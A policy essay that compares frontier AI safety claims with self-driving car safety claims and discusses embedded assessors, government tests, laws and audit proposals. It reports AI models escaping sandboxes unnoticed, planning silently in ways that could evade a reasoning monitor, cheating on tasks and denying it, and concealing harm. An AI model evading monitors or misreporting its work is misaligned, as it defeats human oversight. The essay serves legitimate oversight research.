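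The tests also bear on OpenAI's claim that reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best among tested models was about six minutes. If a model can plan that much silently, a monitor that reads its written reasoning may find nothing to flag. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than AISI had expected. Still, the monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex actions, and models struggled to keep forbidden content out of reasoning tens of thousands of words long.

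### Assessors inside the companies

The companies hold much of the evidence that would settle such questions. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with continuing access to a company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it was giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to redact some sensitive findings. It also supplies the six METR staff with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

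On November 5, 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its redaction right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

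Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. Tesla also cited competitive harm when it kept its crash data secret. Anthropic's argument is stronger, because helping rivals build powerful models sooner could itself be dangerous, but outsiders can't judge whether a particular redaction helps prevent that. METR's opinion is useful, but outsiders can't redo its analysis as IIHS could with Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

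OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September it published principles for outside assessors that included time for the company to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. In November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organizations:

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months to look for attempts by models to subvert their developers' controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
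- **METR** will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

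Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest terms. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

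Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under this rule, an assessor who learned about the dragged pedestrian from a Cruise engineer would have needed the video or Cruise's confirmation before publishing. The rule does protect OpenAI from an employee's mistaken remark, and Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable.

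OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of that (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls far short. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it plans a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027.

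Payment is less of a problem than one might expect. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, and Transluce is not accepting any for its pilot. Both use computing that the developer pays for. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in free credits on the Hugging Face investigation, which is little compared with the roughly $71 million in commitments it had raised over six months by August 2026. Goodfire's position is more awkward. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work.

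The greater weakness is that outside evaluators depend on developers for access. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI set the dates to be covered and excluded its planned remedies and earlier incidents that occurred during training. It initially planned to give the investigators two days on its premises. After METR and a colleague from Redwood Research pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. The extra access improved the investigation, but another company could have refused it.

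Access has also led to findings that outsiders could hardly have made. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But METR has acknowledged that its methods for reviewing a developer's claims would not work against a developer that was trying to game the review.

Assessors can also compare companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR study the risks from agents they used internally. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

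### Government tests and public trackers

AISI is part of a UK government department, so it doesn't depend on developers for money. It designs its own tests, but developers decide whether to give it a model before release. AISI published results for one recent model under the code name DERWENT, without identifying its developer. In the weakest sandbox, that model escaped unnoticed in 32 percent of the attempts it carried out. The result adds to the overall trend, but people can't use it to choose between products because they don't know whose model it was.

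AISI has also tested safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, reports that every system tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. But the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Hours of expert effort are a sensible measure of how strong safeguards are, though the figure will fall if someone finds a quicker method.

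AISI also tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all of them cheated and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. To estimate how many, it ran the monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. The correction for unreported human crashes similarly accounts for missed cases.

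In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. By August the White House had announced a framework for evaluating these models but was not making it public, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. Without the text, outsiders can't tell what the tests cover or what counts as passing. The government can delay a model, however. Lawfare reported that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1.

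Gray Swan's tracker is the most open of these checks. The company writes its own tests, keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, and publishes every result. Because it runs the same tests on different developers' models, its results are more like closed-course crash tests than road statistics. On its cheating test, GPT-6.2 Astra's average rate over 25 scenarios was low, at 0.8 percent. The reliability of such a figure depends on the number of runs. If there were ten per scenario, 0.8 percent would be two cases of cheating in 250 runs, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1 to 2.9 percent.

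Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break models' safeguards. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8 percent) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3 percent for the hardest model to 11.4 percent for the easiest. If attempts were independent, an attacker who kept trying would have an even chance of breaking the hardest model within about 230 tries and the easiest within six. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and differ in skill. Only about a quarter of the participants succeeded at all.

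Gray Swan sets the scope and controls publication, so developers have less influence over its results than over those of embedded assessors. It pays the contest prizes, which have totaled more than $1 million. But the arrangement isn't wholly separate from the industry, since its changelog credits Meta on the cheating test. Gray Swan also can't see training data or companies' internal models.

### What the law requires

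California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act impose some duties on frontier developers. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The table gives the main requirements of the laws as enacted and of the code.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
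|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay; under the code, first reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside audit | Not required; developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Not required | Not required by the Act; signatories of the code commit to outside evaluation, with exceptions |
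| False statements | Illegal if materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | State attorney general can sue | Fines for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information on request |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's strictest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above a set amount of computing. The state's ban on false statements comes closest to regulating safety claims directly, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's claim of "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably be lawful, since the company's central estimate was below two. The ban might not cover an exaggerated claim about how rarely a model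 cheats unless the claim concerned catastrophic risk.

The EU code goes furthest on outside evaluation, but its signatories can skip that evaluation if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer initially decides whether either exception applies, although the European Commission can ask for its reasons.

California's narrow definition of a reportable incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack apparently injured nobody, so whether OpenAI had to report it would depend on how one reads the deception provision. By contrast, NHTSA's order requires companies to report many crashes in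 which nobody is hurt.

California also exempts incident reports from its public records law. From 2027 the state's emergency office must publish an annual summary without identifying details, so outsiders won't be able to examine individual incidents as IIHS did with Waymo's crashes. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. None of the three laws requires developers to publish how much their models are used, so the public could not calculate an incident rate even with complete counts.

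## A verification regime for frontier AI safety claims

A developer could comply with all of these laws and still publish a safety claim that nobody outside the company can test. The car cases suggest how to fix this, because outsiders who tried to check the failed claims usually lacked specific information, such as mileage or original records.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for checking AI developers. Under the proposal, outside auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against set standards. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if audits became compulsory. Not all the co-authors endorse every point.

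### Fixing the claim before the count

Tesla's safety multiple for FSD went from ten to seven to nine, and Cruise's headline reduction rose from 54 to 65 percent although the underlying record had not changed. Both companies may have been honest, but a company that can revise its method after seeing the result will tend to keep the revisions that make its product look safer. Scientists guard against this through preregistration: they write down the question, the measure and the criterion for success before collecting results. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same for AI audits.

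A developer would register the outcome, the comparison, the number of tasks and the exact model version. It would also have to register the model's instructions, tools and safety filters, because changing any of these can change how the same model behaves. For example, it might claim that a particular version of its coding agent, with its standard filters on, deletes data outside its assigned task in fewer than one in a million tasks. If the developer later narrowed the definition of "deletes", anyone could compare the new definition with the registered one.

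Registration alone would not stop a developer from playing down a less flattering measure, as Waymo did with police-reported crashes. Auditors therefore need the freedom to define their own measures and to widen their inquiry when they find something unexpected.

### Exposure, incidents and near misses

NHTSA collects crash reports without mileage, and AI incident reports similarly omit how much the systems are used. A better rule would require developers to report the number of tasks along with incidents, broken down by task type and including internal use. Developers may not want rivals to see how much customers use their models, but a regulator could keep the totals confidential and publish only the incident rates.

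An auditor could check the totals through compute accounting, the tracking of what a company does with its computing hardware. Brundage and colleagues concede that this is technically hard and expect less intensive audits to accept the company's figures without checking them. That may be acceptable when the reported improvement is large. Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage threefold to reverse the IIHS result, but a small error in a developer's totals could produce a claimed 6 percent improvement.

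Companies also need a common definition of an incident. For an attack like the one on Hugging Face, they could report both the event and the number of agents involved, as crash statistics record both crashes and vehicles.

The definition should include near misses. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses without adding to its crash rate. Brundage and colleagues conclude from aviation and nuclear power that near misses often precede serious failures. For an AI agent, a near miss could be a harmful action that a monitor blocked or that failed only because a password had expired. NHTSA refused to collect near misses from carmakers because of the burden, but AI developers can search their logs automatically.

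A greater difficulty is that a company that looks harder will find more problems, as Austin did when it put cameras on its school buses. Punishing companies for high totals would discourage them from looking. Regulators should therefore ask how each company detects near misses and use the reports to find faults, not to rank companies.

### Records, samples and secrets

To catch an omission like Cruise's failure to report the dragging, an assessor has to compare the company's account with the original records, and the assessor has to be the one who chooses which records to examine. If 5 percent of a developer's incident reports leave out something important, a random sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one such report, but the chance could be zero if the developer picks the 60.

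The assessor should also choose the benchmark. IIHS did so for Waymo, whereas Cruise helped build its own. Great Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter benchmark than the average driver in Waymo's comparison. For an AI agent, an assessor might have to create a human benchmark by giving professionals a sample of the same tasks.

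Developers object that this much access would expose their secrets. In June 2026 the technology industry group NetChoice said the audits and data-sharing in a draft federal bill could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The danger is real, because someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can run it without the developer's safeguards, and nobody can take the copy back.

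Companies considering a merger share confidential data through "clean teams", whose members take no part in decisions where seeing it would create a conflict of interest. To protect developers' secrets, AI auditors could work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices, and different auditors could see different parts of the system. Anthropic and AISI have also tried using PySyft software and secure hardware to run evaluations that protect both sides' information. They have tested this only on small systems that were not in commercial use, so for now the most sensitive inspections will probably need people in the developer's building.

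Even when an auditor can see a company's secrets, someone must decide what the public may see. Tesla largely made that decision itself for its robotaxi crash narratives, as did Anthropic for METR's November report. Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputes over redaction to an arbitrator or a standards body. The company's board, and sometimes regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed as fair. This would protect real secrets without giving the final decision to a company that benefits from withholding information.

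### One harmful action in a million tasks

A developer might claim that its coding agent deletes data outside its assigned task in fewer than one in a million tasks. By the rule of three, the developer would need about three million representative tasks with no such deletion to show this with 95 percent confidence.

That calculation assumes that the developer notices every deletion. If its monitoring catches only a share d of them, and the true rate is p, the rate of detected deletions is d × p. Using that rate in the rule of three gives:

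tasks needed = 3 ÷ (d × p)

For a rate of one in a million, that is 3/d million tasks.

| Share of harmful actions that monitoring catches | Tasks needed with none detected |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 million |
| 90% | 3.3 million |
| 50% | 6 million |
| 10% | 30 million |
| 1% | 300 million |

The developer has to estimate d as well. An assessor could plant harmful actions in the logs and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 9 of 10, the 95 percent lower bound on d is about 0.61, and the developer should plan for 5 million tasks. If it catches 90 of 100, the lower bound is about 0.84 and the requirement falls to 3.6 million. (Combining two 95 percent bounds guarantees only 90 percent confidence overall.)

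Planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones, especially if the model conceals what it is doing. If the monitor never catches a certain kind of harmful action, d is zero for that kind, and we can learn nothing about it from any number of clean tasks.

The developer must also fix the number of tasks in advance and report every attempt. An agent with a true deletion rate of one in a million has a 5 percent chance of completing three million tasks without a deletion. A developer that ran this test 14 times would have about an even chance of at least one clean run to publish. A run with one deletion would have to cover about 4.7 million tasks to support the same claim, even with perfect monitoring.

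An average can also hide danger in a small share of tasks. If 1 percent of tasks involve managing backups, a sample of three million includes only 30,000 backup tasks. If none of those leads to a deletion, the shown deletion rate for backup work is below one in 10,000, a hundred times weaker than the overall claim. Waymo's average had the same weakness around stopped school buses.

Whether one in a million is good enough depends on how severe the harm is and how much people use the agent. At 100 million tasks a day, an agent with that failure rate would delete the wrong data about 100 times a day. That might be tolerable if customers can restore their files, but not if the agent is managing a hospital's records.

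### Why catastrophic risk needs a safety case

Even a perfect result in this test would be weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. The agent may never have an opportunity to cause one during three million ordinary coding tasks. A model that attempts harm only when it is likely to succeed could also have a clean record until the first disaster.

A developer therefore has to argue from causes, and a safety case sets out that argument so that others can attack it. For example, a developer might argue that its agent won't escape with its own weights because it lacks the skill, because network controls would stop the transfer, and because a monitor would raise the alarm in time. Each reason needs its own evidence. The developer could support the last one with tests of the monitor, including an estimate of d.

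An independent challenger looks for the weakest step in a safety argument. Cruise's cars were designed to make an emergency stop after hitting a pedestrian head-on but to pull over after a side impact. Someone reviewing that design before the crash could have asked what would happen if the software mistook one for the other. In AI, METR did not need an accident to find that Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 was inadequately supported.

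The challenger should also ask whether the safeguards could fail together. If an agent has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past the network controls and a 1 in 100 chance of evading the monitor, its chance of doing both is 1 in 10,000 when the two are independent. If the same skill defeats both, the chance could be close to 1 in 100.

Unless someone challenges it, a safety case presents only the developer's side of the argument. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting manufacturers certify too much of their own work. A safety case can also miss problems. Waymo had a safety case, but its release process still let through the 2025 update that sent cars past stopped school buses. Developers need to keep counting incidents after release, partly to find out where the safety case was wrong.

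A safety case can be sound for one product while the company runs something riskier elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of a safe public model could miss an internal version with fewer restrictions. They want auditors to assess the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, but acknowledge that combining these assessments into one safety case still needs research.

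### When the model or its use changes

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding should list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. They admit that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review. If every small edit to a model's instructions triggered a review, auditors would never finish, but a rule that ignored routine updates would have missed the update behind Waymo's school-bus recall.

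As a workable default, software would repeat the registered tests on every release, and auditors would review the system if the results changed or the model gained new capabilities. A change in use, such as letting drivers text while using FSD, should also prompt an audit. Similarly, an agent tested with a person approving each action would need a new assessment before a company let it run unattended.

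A serious objection to this regime is that AI development may outpace it. The shortest audits that Brundage and colleagues describe take a few weeks, and more thorough ones take months, by which time the developer may have released another model. They propose that auditors review slow-changing matters, such as how a company decides to release a model, once or twice a year. A major training run or release would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor whatever changes daily. Much of an audit would then carry over from one model to the next.

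The statistical claims would not carry over. A popular agent might complete three million tasks in a few days, but one that completes a million a month would need three months, which may be longer than the model stays on sale. Its developer would have to make a weaker claim. With perfect monitoring, 300,000 tasks without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 100,000.

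### Penalties for false or partial statements

Great Britain's Act is a useful model for punishing companies that mislead a safety regulator. Under section 24, a company that runs self-driving vehicles, or is seeking permission to, commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to their safety, or fails to provide safety information that the law requires. Information is relevant if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine, or both.

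The Act raises the maximum prison sentence to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a greater risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Sections 26 and 27 extend liability for the basic offence to the person the company nominated as responsible for the information, and to senior managers who consent to or connive in the offence.

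The American charge over Cruise's false report involved intent, which a British prosecutor would not have to prove. Instead, Cruise would have to prove that it had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. That would be difficult because more than 100 people had attended a meeting about the dragging. Cruise could still argue that NHTSA was not misled because the company had sent it the full video.

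These offences remain untested. Sections 24 to 27 were not in force on June 11, 2026, and Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reported in late July that much of the Act still depended on secondary legislation.

The marketing restrictions are closer to taking effect and are due to apply fully from January 7, 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026). Section 78 lets the government reserve certain words for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving, and section 79 bans communications likely to confuse people about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself. The eight reserved terms include "driverless" and "self-driving", so Tesla could not market Full Self-Driving under that name in Great Britain for cars without authorisation. Breaking either rule can lead to up to two years in prison.

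Neither part of the Act directly covers a claim like "ten times safer". Section 24 applies to what a company tells the government, so it would not cover Cruise's false account to journalists. The marketing sections concern whether a car can drive itself. General consumer law may fill some of the gap. Morgan Lewis explains that Britain's competition authority can fine a company up to 10 percent of its global turnover for misleading consumers, without first going to court.

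An AI law could apply section 24's test to system cards and registered claims as well as to reports to the government. Anthropic's public statement about how much AI was speeding up its research was accurate, but a reasonable observer might have judged the risk differently after seeing the private estimate. Lawmakers could also copy section 78 by reserving a phrase such as "independently audited" for audits that meet a published standard.

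Heavy penalties may lead companies to say less. The due-diligence defence protects careful companies that make mistakes, and a law could add protection for those that promptly correct them. The law would also have to require a minimum set of disclosures, because otherwise companies would be safest saying nothing.

The British Act is a poorer model for openness. Section 42 makes it an offence for officials to pass on information they obtain from companies, unless regulations or another law allow it or they have a defence such as the company's consent. The government must publish an annual report on how self-driving vehicles perform, but the report may not give outsiders enough information to repeat the analysis, as IIHS did for Waymo.

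### Rival plans for auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. They call their cost estimates loose.

| Level | Length | What it can find | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Obvious failures, while mostly taking the company's word | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Careless practices and selective reporting of test results | $1 million or more |
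| 3 | Several years | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, even by a determined company | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second, in the near term, for the most advanced. They consider the third very difficult today and the fourth infeasible. At the recommended levels, auditors would be more likely to catch an error, like the missing mileage behind the Autosteer figure, than a deliberate attempt to mislead. The law would therefore still need penalties and whistleblower protections.

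The nonprofit Fathom promotes a different plan, based on licensed private verifiers. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets the safety outcomes, competing organizations check whether AI systems meet them, and developers take part voluntarily in return for a trusted signal and clearer legal standing. California adopted a voluntary version, SB 813, in September 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported.

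The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require the largest developers to undergo verification. According to BillTrack50's summary, licensed verifiers would continuously assess whether these developers' safety frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risk, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override new state rules on auditing and incident reporting. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in a House committee.

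The two camps overlap, and one of Brundage's co-authors works at Fathom. Both want private organizations to do the audits under public supervision, and both want someone to be able to strike off a bad auditor. They differ, at least in emphasis, on several points:

- **Participation.** Fathom's model lets companies opt in, although it supports the compulsory federal bill. Brundage and colleagues want the whole industry to take part, because otherwise careful companies bear the cost while careless ones avoid scrutiny. The car record supports them, since the companies with the best results had the most reason to publish.
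- **What auditors judge.** King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the federal bill for having verifiers assess whether a developer's framework is adequate "when followed properly". Brundage and colleagues would also check whether the company follows it. Uber had a rule against using phones at the wheel but rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown operators breaking it.
- **Legal rewards.** Under a Connecticut pilot that Fathom supports, developers that pass verification gain evidence they can use in civil lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving developers broad protection from lawsuits in exchange for shallow audits.
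- **Competition.** Fathom expects rival verifiers to improve one another's methods. Brundage and colleagues worry that developers will shop around for a lenient one.

The last disagreement matters most if developers choose and pay their auditors. Enron and Wirecard both collapsed in accounting scandals that their auditors had failed to prevent. Financial rules often treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An AI auditor with five equal clients would get 20 percent of its fees from each. It would need at least seven to get below 15 percent, and there may be too few frontier developers to give every auditor that many.

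Supporters say private verifiers can move faster than a government agency. The NTSB, a public body, produced the fullest account of Uber's failures, and IIHS, a private one, produced the best recount of Waymo's crashes. Neither took payment from the company it was examining. By contrast, the law firm Cruise hired took a milder view of the company's conduct than prosecutors later did, although it also uncovered much that embarrassed the company. A public body that assigned auditors and paid them from a levy on developers would remove the clearest conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives to client payment by the end of 2026.

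The cost of audits could still hurt small companies. The basic audit would cost about 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a developer at California's $500 million threshold, but 6 to 12 percent for one with revenue of $5 million. The federal bill's sponsors have limited compulsory verification to "very large" developers, whereas their June draft would have covered every large one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). But size is an imperfect guide to risk. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence Inc., which does not prioritize releasing products. A revenue threshold could miss such a company however capable its models became. A public fund could pay for audits of small developers whose models are dangerous enough to need them.

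Finding enough qualified people may be harder than finding the money. The experts who know frontier models best often work for the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone who holds shares in a company from leading its audit, but would let recent employees do narrow technical work under someone else's direction. They also suggest training academics, including graduate students, to audit. They warn that demanding more audits than qualified people can carry out would encourage corner-cutting, which is a good reason to begin with the few companies whose models could do the most harm.
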